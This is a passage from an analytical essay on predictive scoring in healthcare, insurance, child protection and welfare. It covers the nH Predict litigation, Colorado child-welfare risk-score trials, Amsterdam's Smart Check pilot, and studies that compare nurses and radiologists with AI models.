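*Repairing Innovation* (2020), by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, describes how nurses phoned doctors about patients flagged by software. The calls reversed the usual order, since a nurse was now telling a doctor which patient to worry about, based on a score neither could fully explain. The nurses therefore read the patient's chart before calling so they could offer more than the score. They called when the doctor was less likely to be overwhelmed, and learned how individual doctors preferred to hear such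 news. Elish and Watkins call this repair work because it mended the disruption the software had caused. Hospitals can easily overlook this work when they credit a program with better results.

It is hard to say whether the nurses saw patients differently. They first encountered many patients as a score and a chart, which is the kind of distance critics of medicine complain about. But because of the score, an experienced nurse also looked at the chart of somebody who might otherwise have lain unnoticed in a corridor.

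Other ethnographies found that clinicians treated predictions as one piece of evidence among several. Claire Maiers, who observed a neonatal intensive care unit for a study published in 2017, found that staff weighed an infection-risk score together with other tests and their own impressions of the baby. Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina (2022) followed doctors who used AI for diagnosis in three departments of a large American hospital. In two departments, doctors mostly disregarded the AI's result when it differed from their own judgment, because they couldn't find out what it was based on. Only the doctors in the third, who were looking for lung cancer, regularly worked through the disagreements and sometimes changed their minds.

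These researchers mainly watched and interviewed clinicians, so their findings don't show how patients felt. The findings are evidence against the idea that clinicians automatically focus on a score instead of the patient. But these clinicians all had professional authority and some time to think, and triage nurses have much less time. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, a study from China, reports that triage nurses have three to five minutes in total to cover the complaint, vital signs and medical history.

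In Taylor's study, nurses who often agreed with the software generally did better than the software alone, while those who seldom agreed did worse. Taylor and colleagues caution that the first group may simply have been better nurses, who knew when the recommendation was right. If so, an administrator who ordered all nurses to agree could remove the judgement that made those nurses better than the software.

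### How a prediction can become a limit

In the United States, people on Medicare, the public insurance for older people, can choose to get their benefits from a private insurer through a Medicare Advantage plan. A member who breaks a hip may need several weeks in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. Medicare covers the stay only while the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can't practically get it elsewhere, so somebody has to decide when the patient no longer meets those conditions.

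For members of UnitedHealthcare, naviHealth has done that job since July 2019. UnitedHealth Group bought the company the following year. Its software, nH Predict, compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Wendell Potter is a former insurance executive and now a critic of the industry. Optum, the UnitedHealth division that runs naviHealth, says the estimate takes account of the patient's thinking, mobility and ability to manage daily activities, and that facilities and carers use it to plan the patient's recovery.

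An estimate like this can be useful to everyone. A family that expects her home in about two and a half weeks can fit a handrail and arrange for someone to be there. The dispute is about whether naviHealth treated the estimate as a limit.

According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, deal with facilities and families. The company says a coordinator can approve care but can't deny it. If she can't establish that a stay is medically necessary, she passes the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who reviews the patient's records and decides. In this account, nH Predict provides information to the coordinators but does not make the denials.

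Families of former patients allege otherwise in a lawsuit filed in November 2023, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) lists similar cases, including a man who had four stays that the insurer allegedly stopped covering after about 19, 10, 12 and 14 days. The plaintiffs allege that the company disciplines or dismisses employees who depart from nH Predict's recommendations.

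The coordinators' targets are stronger evidence than those lengths of stay, which are inconclusive because a physician's own judgement would also vary from patient to patient. Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

Suppose the goal applied to a coordinator's whole caseload, and she had 20 patients projected to stay 17 days each. Their projected stays would total 340 days, and her margin would be 3.4 days across all 20. If one patient caught a chest infection and stayed four days longer, she would miss the target unless another went home early. She still couldn't deny care, but she could decide whose case to send to a medical director, and when. So even if physicians signed every denial, the prediction could have largely determined which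 patients were considered for one.

The other main piece of evidence is the insurer's denial rate. The plaintiffs cite an October 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee, which found that in 2019 UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay, and in 2022 it denied 22.7%. The warehouse studies lacked this sort of before-and-after comparison. But 2019 is only partly a "before" year, since naviHealth started work in the middle of it. The software also came with another company's reviewers, training and targets, and the pandemic followed within months. The figures are good evidence that the insurer began to treat these patients more strictly, but much weaker evidence that an algorithm was the cause.

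Insurers also had reasons to refuse care before they had nH Predict. UnitedHealth notes that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and that plans are expected under the rules to review whether care is necessary. The plaintiffs object to replacing a decision about the individual patient with an estimate based on other patients.

### Why 90% is not an error rate

The lawsuit over nH Predict alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. News stories and social media posts often report the 90% figure as nH Predict's error rate.

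At those rates, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180. Nobody would review the other 99,800, so the share of wrongful denials could in principle be anywhere from 0.18% to almost 100%. Neither extreme is likely. People probably appeal more often when they have a strong case, so the appealed denials are probably wrong more often than the rest. But many patients with equally strong cases are ill, confused or exhausted, and have nobody to write an appeal for them.

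An error rate for all decisions would also have to include approvals. If the insurer denied 22.7% of requests, it would have approved about 340,000 alongside those 100,000 denials, and patients presumably wouldn't want to dispute most of the approvals. nH Predict also produces a number of days rather than a denial, so its error would be the difference between that number and the days of care the patient turned out to need. An appeal doesn't measure this difference, and the insurer may lose one because a doctor has sent in better records.

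Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are less dramatic but cover far more cases. Potter reports that in 2023 insurers decided nearly 50 million requests for prior authorisation and denied 3.2 million of them. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, far more than the 0.2% in the lawsuit, and won more than 80% of those appeals. That comes to roughly 300,000 reversals, or about one denial in ten. Insurers probably refuse a good deal of care they should have paid for, but these figures don't show how much of that is due to software.

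The figures also show how much a right of appeal depends on people using it. If few members appeal, an insurer can offer every member a hearing, reverse most of the denials that are appealed, and still save money on others that would have been overturned on appeal.

### What the court has decided so far

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty to carry out a contract in good faith. UnitedHealthcare had stated in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The remaining claims depend on whether the company kept that promise, not on whether nH Predict is accurate.

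UnitedHealth then asked for discovery to begin with only the named patients, and the court refused. On 9 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents, some going back to January 2017. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial* reports that the documents include policies for handling claims, analyses of nH Predict, the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, and performance reviews and pay data for coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth had argued that records from before July 2019 were irrelevant. Elkins disagreed because those records could show how policies and incentives changed once the software was in use.

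These records could help separate the software's influence from that of the targets. If coordinators' reviews began to mention projected days only after 2019, and referrals to medical directors then clustered around the predicted date, UnitedHealth's account would be hard to believe. If denials were already rising in 2018, the algorithm would look less important. But Elkins refused the plaintiffs' requests for nH Predict's source code, its underlying medical guidelines and all employees' disciplinary records, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial*. Optum told Becker's that physicians decide what is medically necessary, and that claims that naviHealth is used to deny coverage "are false".

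In the latest dispute, the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance. UnitedHealth wanted to answer with the filed-rate defence, which bars courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has approved. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on 1 September Elkins allowed the company to add this defence. She also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts and told both sides to propose new dates for other deadlines.

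*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set an earlier timetable, which gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask that the case proceed on behalf of all affected members, with a trial possible from December 2027. Georgetown Law's docket shows a further scheduling order on 18 September. The court has not decided in any of these rulings whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians.

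Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a lawsuit based on nearly identical facts. Plaintiffs suing Cigna allege that a different program let doctors reject claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, physicians formally made every decision but did not meaningfully consider any patient's case. Requiring a human to sign each denial gives patients little protection unless that person has the time to read the file and the freedom to disagree.

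### Paying companies to find unnecessary care

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has mostly paid claims first and reviewed them later. It required fewer than 400,000 prior authorisations in 2023, compared with 50 million for the private plans. In January 2026 its administrator, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), launched a six-year trial of a stricter approach called WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. The trial covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

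CMS chose a short list of treatments it considers prone to overuse, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. In each state, a technology company uses AI to help review requests for them. A doctor can ask for approval beforehand, or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Only a qualified clinician may reject a request, and the doctor can then resubmit it.

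Refusing an operation that wouldn't help can spare the patient the risks of surgery as well as save money. But CMS pays WISeR contractors a share of the spending their reviews avert, adjusted for their performance on quality measures. They therefore earn more when less care goes ahead, whereas a nurse using triage software has no personal stake in whether a patient gets level 3 or level 4. If a patient gives up on an operation she needed, it will look like a saving unless someone checks.

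## Citizens scored by the state: welfare and child protection

In welfare and child protection agencies, scores help determine whom the state investigates. Unlike patients, who have usually asked for the care that an insurer's software helps to limit, a family reported to child protection hasn't asked for anything and may never learn that somebody reported it. Child protection agencies also have powers that no employer or insurer has, such as putting children in foster care. Welfare offices can't do that, but some can demand a claimant's bank statements and visit without warning.

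### From old records to an investigation

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes how developers built a risk score for one large Colorado county. They used about 500,000 reports about children made between 2010 and 2014. For each child, they had several hundred facts from state records, mostly about the household's earlier dealings with child protection, and they knew whether the child had entered foster care within two years. A statistical method weighted each fact by how much it helped predict foster care placement and dropped the facts that added little. The developers left out race, ethnicity and disability.

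The resulting formula estimates the chance that a newly reported child will go into foster care within two years, and the software converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.5%, 15 means 14%, and 20 means 48%. About six in seven children who score 15 will therefore stay at home during those two years, even though a 15 sounds alarming on a scale that ends at 20.

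Suppose a teacher phones the county because a boy keeps coming to school hungry. A hotline worker writes down the complaint, and on the next weekday morning a team of about five social workers reads it, looks up the family's history and usually checks the score. The score uses only older records, so the teacher's complaint doesn't affect it. If nobody has reported the family before, the boy will probably get a low score however hungry he is. The team must then decide unanimously whether to send an investigator, and it sends one for about 30% of reports.

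The team uses discretion, but so did the neighbours and teachers who chose years earlier which families to report, and the caseworkers and judges who chose which children to remove. The score therefore predicts what the authorities are likely to do about a child, which isn't quite the same as how much danger the child is in. Grimon and Mills compared the scores with hospital records that the developers had never seen, and found that children with higher scores had more hospital visits of the kinds that doctors associate with abuse and neglect.

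### Why most alarms are false

An advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates in Amsterdam told the city that only about 3% of welfare applications are fraudulent. Suppose a fairly good program screens 10,000 applications, 300 of them fraudulent. It flags 80% of the fraudulent applications and only 10% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 240 | 60 | 300 |
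| Honest | 970 | 8,730 | 9,700 |
| Total | 1,210 | 8,790 | 10,000 |

Four out of five flagged applicants are honest, because honest applicants far outnumber fraudulent ones. For even half of the flags to be correct, the program would have to flag fewer than 2.5% of honest applicants while still catching 80% of the fraud.

The program is still useful to the investigators. They find 240 frauds in the 1,210 files it flags, nearly seven times the 36 or so they would find for the same work by picking files at random. But most of the people it flags are innocent, and how much a false alarm harms those 970 people depends on what happens to them next. A clerk who rereads their forms does them little harm, but an inspector who visits them and delays their payments may do a lot.

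False alarms are harder to count in child protection. In Douglas County, also in Colorado, 35% of children with the top score of 20 went into care within two years. Some of the other 65% were never in danger. Others may have been in danger until the agency helped their family, or may have remained in danger without anyone noticing.

### What caseworkers do with the number

Researchers have usually had to ask caseworkers afterwards how they used a risk score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) instead draws on verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, where teams discussed 207 reports. The county had only recently introduced its score and chose at random which teams could see it. Those teams were supposed to discuss each report before looking at the score.

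Caseworkers largely ignored scores in the middle of the range. They had to decide whether to investigate, and a score of 8 or 12 didn't favor either choice. "That's a very neutral number for me," one said about a 12. The screen also showed the percentage of children placed in care at each score, but nobody discussed it.

They paid more attention to very high and very low scores, and were pleased when these matched what they had already decided. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that agreed with it. When a score disagreed, caseworkers explained why the program must be wrong:

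- It gave too much weight to history. One team decided against investigating a child with a score of 19 because the concerns about the parents were old and the agency had already looked into them.
- It overreacted to particular facts. A team put one high score down to the parents' drinking, although they had been sober for two weeks.
- It lacked context. The program couldn't take account of a bitter custody dispute that made one parent's accusations less credible, or of a social worker who was already visiting.

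The caseworkers were partly guessing about how the program worked. Some admitted they hadn't read the training material, and several thought the program used the parents' criminal records, which it didn't. But their main complaint was accurate, since the score left out everything in the new report.

Only two decisions changed because of a score. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but reconsidered some unexplained cuts after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a caseworker who saw a score of 20 became uncomfortable leaving an allegation of sexual abuse to colleagues who already had the family's file open. Across all the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no statistical link between the score and the decision.

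This is good evidence against the idea that officials stop thinking once they have a number. But it comes from one county in the score's early days, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. Two patterns might also worry a parent. A team that has misjudged a family will feel surer of itself if the score happens to agree, and both changed decisions went towards more intervention.

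### When the score sets the pay

Unlike the Colorado teams, who could disregard a score they disagreed with, caseworkers at a child-welfare agency in Wisconsin had to use the score, so they changed its inputs. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports on a two-year ethnography of the agency, in which Saxena sat in on 80 meetings and interviewed 20 staff.

The agency assessed each foster child with the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) questionnaire, which has 104 items. Its designers meant it to help the people around a child discuss the child's needs. But the state used an algorithm to turn the answers into a recommendation for mental-health services, a level of foster home from 1 to 5, and a payment amount for the foster parents.

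Caseworkers learned from older colleagues how to raise the scores without attracting attention. They thought that the basic rate was too low, that good foster homes were scarce, and that a child would have to move again if a family gave up. Some foster parents also pushed for more money. A supervisor described people who had received $1,500 for one child and expected the same for the next, whatever that child was like.

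The payment rule also penalized good care. Caseworkers repeated the assessment every six months, and if a child had become calmer, the foster parents' pay went down. A supervisor complained that people who took a child to therapy and every activity could be paid half as much as people who made no effort.

Staff also altered scores for reasons other than money. One child became severely ill every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to give up work to look after them. The questionnaire covered only the previous 30 days, so staff edited the child's scores beforehand. They also lowered some scores because the algorithm had recommended a residential centre and none had a free place.

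The caseworkers mostly used their discretion for the children's benefit, much as an Amazon manager does when excusing a picker's time at a jammed conveyor. But this made the agency's records of the children inaccurate, and some children were sent to services they didn't need. None of this required AI, since a paper form that decided people's pay would have tempted the caseworkers in the same way.

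The same agency had another tool that staff liked. It guided a team through seven topics, such as what had happened to the child and who the child was close to, and tracked how the answers changed over time. Nobody's pay depended on it. The agency had also spent heavily on training and on meetings at which experienced staff helped new ones, so not all the credit belongs to the tool.

### What happened to the children

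Grimon and Mills ran an experiment covering 4,681 children to test whether a score helps them. For 17 months from November 2020, the Colorado county showed its teams the scores for randomly chosen households and hid the scores for the rest. The researchers then tracked the children through statewide hospital records.

Injury admissions were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. Taken alone, this result is uncertain, because a gap that large would occur about 7 times in 100 if the score made no difference. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit also improved slightly, a change that was just statistically significant. The clearest change was among the worst-off children. Of the children whose teams couldn't see the score, 1.5% were in the worst 1% of the whole sample, compared with 0.6% of those whose teams could, although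 the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

Seeing the score didn't lead teams to investigate more families, or more of the high-scoring ones, so they didn't achieve this by obeying it. Their choices changed in other ways. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it hadn't. The children the teams decided not to investigate also had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards.

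Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on what had just happened. Notes from the meetings fit this explanation. Teams with the score more often mentioned siblings and custody, and more often used words like "new" and "prior". The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases. The experiment didn't compare the score with a simpler prompt, so any reminder to think about history might have worked as well.

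The results on race are striking but rest on very few children. Without the score, Black children with below-average risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores, a gap that nearly disappeared when the score was used. Only 170 children in the experiment were Black, and some of the groups compared had just over 20 of them. The opposite seems to have happened in Allegheny County. According to Saxena and Guha, Cheng and Stapleton (2022) found that the county's score would have produced racially biased decisions, and that call screeners reduced the bias by overruling it.

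Other trials found different effects. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a western US county where a technical fault meant that teams could see scores in the morning but not in the afternoon. Morning teams investigated slightly fewer low-risk families, and chose the less intrusive kind of investigation more often, but the effect faded over time. (Vaithianathan has helped to develop scores like these, including the one that Grimon and Mills tested.)

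*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided services to more of them. Later reports of maltreatment fell, which is encouraging, although a child who has left home is also less likely to be the subject of a new report about that home.

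A score can help caseworkers find children in danger, at least where they are free to disregard it. Using scores, caseworkers in one county intervened a little less with low-risk families, while those in another took more high-risk children into care.

### Two scandals, and what the software did in each

Two of the best-known failures of automated welfare involved much simpler programs than people often suppose, and a great deal of harsh policy.

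In the Netherlands, the tax authority used an algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims that looked suspicious, and for years it treated a claimant's foreign nationality as a reason for suspicion. The algorithm selected the claims, but officials decided what to do about them. As they applied the rules, a parent who couldn't document a small part of the costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit. Officials also investigated whole childminding agencies and treated every parent who used them as a likely cheat. The authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

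Australia's scheme, which became known as Robodebt, used simple arithmetic rather than prediction. From 2015 the government compared what people on benefits had reported earning each fortnight with their annual income in tax records, divided by 26. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, would average A$500 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. The program did the division and sent the letters, but ministers and officials had decided to treat an average as evidence of a debt, to make people disprove it with payslips that might be years old, and to remove most of the human checks. The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

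A clerk with a calculator could have used the Robodebt method to raise one debt, but not hundreds of thousands. Automation let both governments apply a policy of suspicion to far more people than their staff could have handled by hand.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair algorithm

Amsterdam officials knew about the childcare scandal when the city began work in 2019 on Smart Check, a program to decide which welfare applications needed investigating. More than half of the city's investigations of applicants found nothing wrong, and a policy adviser, Harry Bodaar, said this could mean the city had "wrongly harassed people". Officials hoped to investigate fewer applicants and find more errors. They expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from repaying money they shouldn't have received.

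Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 data points, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The city took unusual care over it. It chose a model whose workings people can inspect, and left out gender, nationality and age, along with postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It also commissioned outside reviews, tested for bias and published the program in a public register. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* explains that the city could not refuse an application just because the program had flagged it. One employee would check whether the application needed investigating, a second would investigate, and a third would decide.

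The city also consulted the Participation Council, the advisory body that had pointed out the 3% figure. Officials dropped some variables, including age, in response to its objections. The council still thought the whole experiment was disproportionate and infringed people's rights. It asked the city to stop in March 2022, but the city continued.

The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports later obtained the model and had the city run tests on the real data. Its analysis *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and the Pulitzer Center story show that the bias changed direction during the project.

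| Who chose the applications | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before Smart Check | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, on past applications | Non-Dutch nationals (by 30%), people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as likely), men (by 14%) |
| Corrected model, on past applications | Nationality made little difference, but full-time parents fared worse than under the first model |
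| Corrected model, on live applications | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

The correction changed how much each past case counted in the model's training. Among people whose applications had deserved investigation, the city gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the opposite among people whose applications had been fine.

Even the first model's bias depends on how one measures it. The city measured the share of each group that the model flagged by mistake, which was 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. But among the people it flagged, the model was wrong more often about the Dutch (39.6%) than the non-Dutch (33.3%). Lighthouse Reports explains that when two groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, making a model fairer by one of these measures makes it less fair by another. The city therefore had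 to choose which unfairness mattered more, and it chose to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. That seems reasonable, but it was a political choice, and the city council didn't vote on it. Council members first heard about the project in the month the pilot was due to start.

In the pilot, which ran for a few months in 2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and was no better at finding applications that needed a closer look. Much of this is probably because cases that deserved investigation were rarer in practice than in the training data. Over half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The figures for the first model imply that it caught 44% of the Dutch applicants who deserved investigation and wrongly flagged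 26% of those who didn't. Nearly half of the applicants in that data deserved investigation, and about 40% of the flags were wrong. If only 7% had deserved investigation, the same error rates would have made 89% of the flags wrong.

A higher threshold would have reduced the number of alarms, as Lighthouse Reports notes, but it is less clear why the bias reversed. Part of the reversal may have been chance, since there were so few applications. The city's labels were also somewhat subjective, because investigators could disagree about which applications deserved a closer look.

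Project staff wanted another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He said that he couldn't have justified continuing with such a biased algorithm. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose bias against women and Dutch nationals it had discovered only because it was testing the software. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, pointed out that the city was also choosing a biased process by going back to them. The city had promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but had put it off several times.

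### What claimants think

The Participation Council's distrust doesn't seem unique to Amsterdam. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom were on benefits. In the first two of three studies, participants chose between a public servant and an AI program that was usually faster but wrongly rejected more people. They rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

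On average, people would accept a rise in wrongful rejections of 2.4 percentage points in the US and 5 points in Britain to get a decision a week sooner. Claimants were less willing than others to let the AI decide, by 5.9 points on the scale in the US and 5.7 in Britain. British participants slightly preferred a public servant even when the AI was just as fast and accurate.

Some claimants and non-claimants had to guess each other's answers. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the US and 4.2 in Britain. The error persisted in Britain even though participants could earn a little money for accurate guesses. Knowing somebody on benefits, or having claimed in the past, didn't clearly reduce it. British claimants guessed non-claimants' answers almost exactly, but American claimants were out by 4.8 points.

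The gaps are small, and the two groups overlap a great deal. Respondents also judged imaginary applications, with the AI described as either less accurate than a person or equally accurate, so the surveys are a poor guide to how claimants would feel about a program that made fewer mistakes. The surveys do show that a government that consults the general public about welfare software will mostly hear from people who don't depend on welfare and who somewhat misjudge those who do.

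It is harder to say what claimants want instead. In the third study, which asked Americans to choose between pairs of AI programs, claimants cared about half as much as other people about speed, which is the main thing that governments promise. One might expect them to care about being able to appeal to a human. But when Dong and colleagues told some of the British participants that they could, it made no significant difference to their answers. (A right on paper may not impress people who have tried to use one.)

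### Suspects, or people in danger

Critics say that scoring turns citizens with rights into suspects. Lighthouse Reports (2023) called such a program a "suspicion machine", because a high score can lead fraud investigators to someone who has done nothing unusual. The criticism has some merit even when the score is accurate. An applicant who gets a visit because of her number of past addresses is under suspicion because of what other people with similar files did. She can't show that the score is wrong about her, because it only describes people with files like hers.

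A citizen's standing also depends on whether anyone can explain the system's result to them. Officials could see which facts had led Smart Check to flag an application. The Colorado teams got no explanation of why a child's score was high, so they would have had little to tell a parent who asked.

The records also cover some families more fully than others. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, argued in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the county's files include parents who use public services but not those who pay for a private therapist or drug clinic. Two equally troubled families can then get different scores because one is poorer.

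Welfare offices were suspicious of claimants long before they used software. In 1984 a Dutch welfare office cut off Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, after a neighbour who worked there had secretly noted a male friend's visits. Until 2007 Amsterdam sent someone to the home of every applicant. A good scoring system would spare most applicants that visit, but those still visited might feel accused, which they had no reason to feel when the city visited everyone.

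The opposing argument is that scores direct scarce attention to people in danger, and it is strong in child protection. An agency can't visit every family that somebody reports, and Grimon and Mills calculate that most children in California whose maltreatment was first confirmed between 2014 and 2019 had been reported before without an investigation. The agency has obligations to the child as well as to the parents. In Grimon and Mills's experiment, the agency investigated no more families than before, so the score didn't create additional suspects. A family enters the system because of a specific report, and the score affects only what happens next.

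Welfare fraud detection differs from child protection in most of these respects. Smart Check scored everyone who applied, without any prior suspicion of fraud. It mainly benefited the city budget, although some applicants would have avoided debts. Applicants who were wrongly flagged got nothing in return for the intrusion, whereas a family that child protection investigates by mistake may be offered some help. On the evidence so far, the critics of scoring are largely right about fraud detection, but its defenders have the better case in child protection, provided that caseworkers remain free to disagree with the score.

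The same scoring method can serve different purposes, however. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. It would use similar records and make the same kinds of mistakes, but after a false alarm the city would send a letter offering money to someone who turned out not to qualify.

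## AI as the yardstick for human performance

Amsterdam judged Smart Check by comparing it with the city's caseworkers, but institutions also judge people by comparing them with AI. They do this in at least four ways, and each puts people under a different kind of pressure.

A hospital can ask a nurse and a model for the same prediction and count who is right more often, which makes the model a *rival*. A court can ask why a radiologist missed something that software had flagged, in which case the AI is a *second opinion*. An employer can grade people on how much they use AI, which we can call *scored use*. And a company can refuse to fill a post until somebody shows that AI couldn't do the work, which treats AI as a cheaper *substitute*. (An Amazon picker's rate is none of these, even though software calculates it, because it depends on how fast other people pick.)

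### Nurses against a model

In September and October 2024, triage nurses at six New York hospitals also had to predict, yes or no, whether the hospital would admit each adult patient. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compares the nurses' predictions for 46,912 visits with those of a model trained on earlier visits.

| | Nurses | Model |
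|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were correct | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| Admitted patients correctly identified | 64.8% | 70.8% |
| Predicted admissions that took place | 52.2% | 60.6% |

The model did better than the nurses on every measure, but the percentage of correct predictions is a poor way to compare them. The hospitals admitted only about 19% of these patients, so someone who answered "no" every time would have been right 80.6% of the time, almost as often as the nurses, without identifying a single patient who was admitted. The model got its best result, 86.7%, when the researchers set it to predict admission only if it estimated the chance at 50% or more. At that setting it missed more than half of the patients who were admitted.

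The model also used the judgement of the nurses it was compared with. Its inputs included their triage notes and the urgency level they gave each patient, which was one of its three strongest single predictors. When Nover and colleagues combined the nurses' yes or no with the model's prediction in a simple vote, accuracy didn't improve. This doesn't mean the nurses contributed nothing, because much of what they had noticed was already in the notes and the vote mostly counted the same judgement twice.

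The hospitals wanted these predictions for the modest purpose of preparing beds in time. In Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care*, Jonathan Nover, who runs nursing and emergency services there, compares them to the reservations that hotels and airlines rely on. If ward staff know at noon that they will probably need six beds by evening, they can start clearing them. The researchers write that they meant to support clinical judgement rather than find an alternative to it, but they end by wondering whether AI models alone might be enough for this task. The headline of epocrates' summary, *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025), claims more than the study can support, since the researchers didn't look at staffing or test the model in live use.

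A study from Vilnius University Hospital in Lithuania had the opposite result. According to the European Society for Emergency Medicine's press release *Doctors and nurses are better than AI at triaging patients* (2025), 44 nurses, six doctors and ChatGPT 3.5 sorted written cases into five levels of urgency. The doctors got 70.6% right, the nurses 65.5% and the AI 50.4%. The AI did better than the nurses on the most urgent cases, though perhaps only because it put 29% of all cases into that category, compared with the nurses' 9%.

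The press release's title also overstates the result. The staff beat one general-purpose model from 2022, which was badly out of date by the time the researchers presented the result in September 2025. Current models would probably do much better on written cases. But the test was also unfair to the nurses, who had to work from paper and couldn't take a pulse or ask a follow-up question. In New York, the model had access to what nurses had learned by examining and questioning patients.

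So the results of these comparisons depend heavily on who gets which information, and both studies reduce triage to picking a category. A triage nurse also has to get a frightened man to admit how many tablets he took, and may notice that a woman's husband is answering all her questions. A hospital that measured only predictions would have no record of this work, and would come to view its nurses as a slightly worse prediction model. Neither study describes a hospital that judged its nurses this way. The risk is that an administrator will read "AI outperforms nurses" as a finding about nursing as a whole, rather than about choosing triage categories.

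### When the software saw it and the doctor didn't

A radiologist misses bleeding on a brain scan, and the patient suffers lasting damage and sues. Does it matter whether an AI program had flagged the scan?

In a vignette experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested whether information about AI changes how mock jurors judge a radiologist who missed an abnormality. Of the 1,334 jurors, 652 read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer. Within each group, the researchers randomly varied what jurors learned about AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share in each condition who sided with the patient.

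| What jurors learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears have an abnormality | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of the scans it flags have nothing wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

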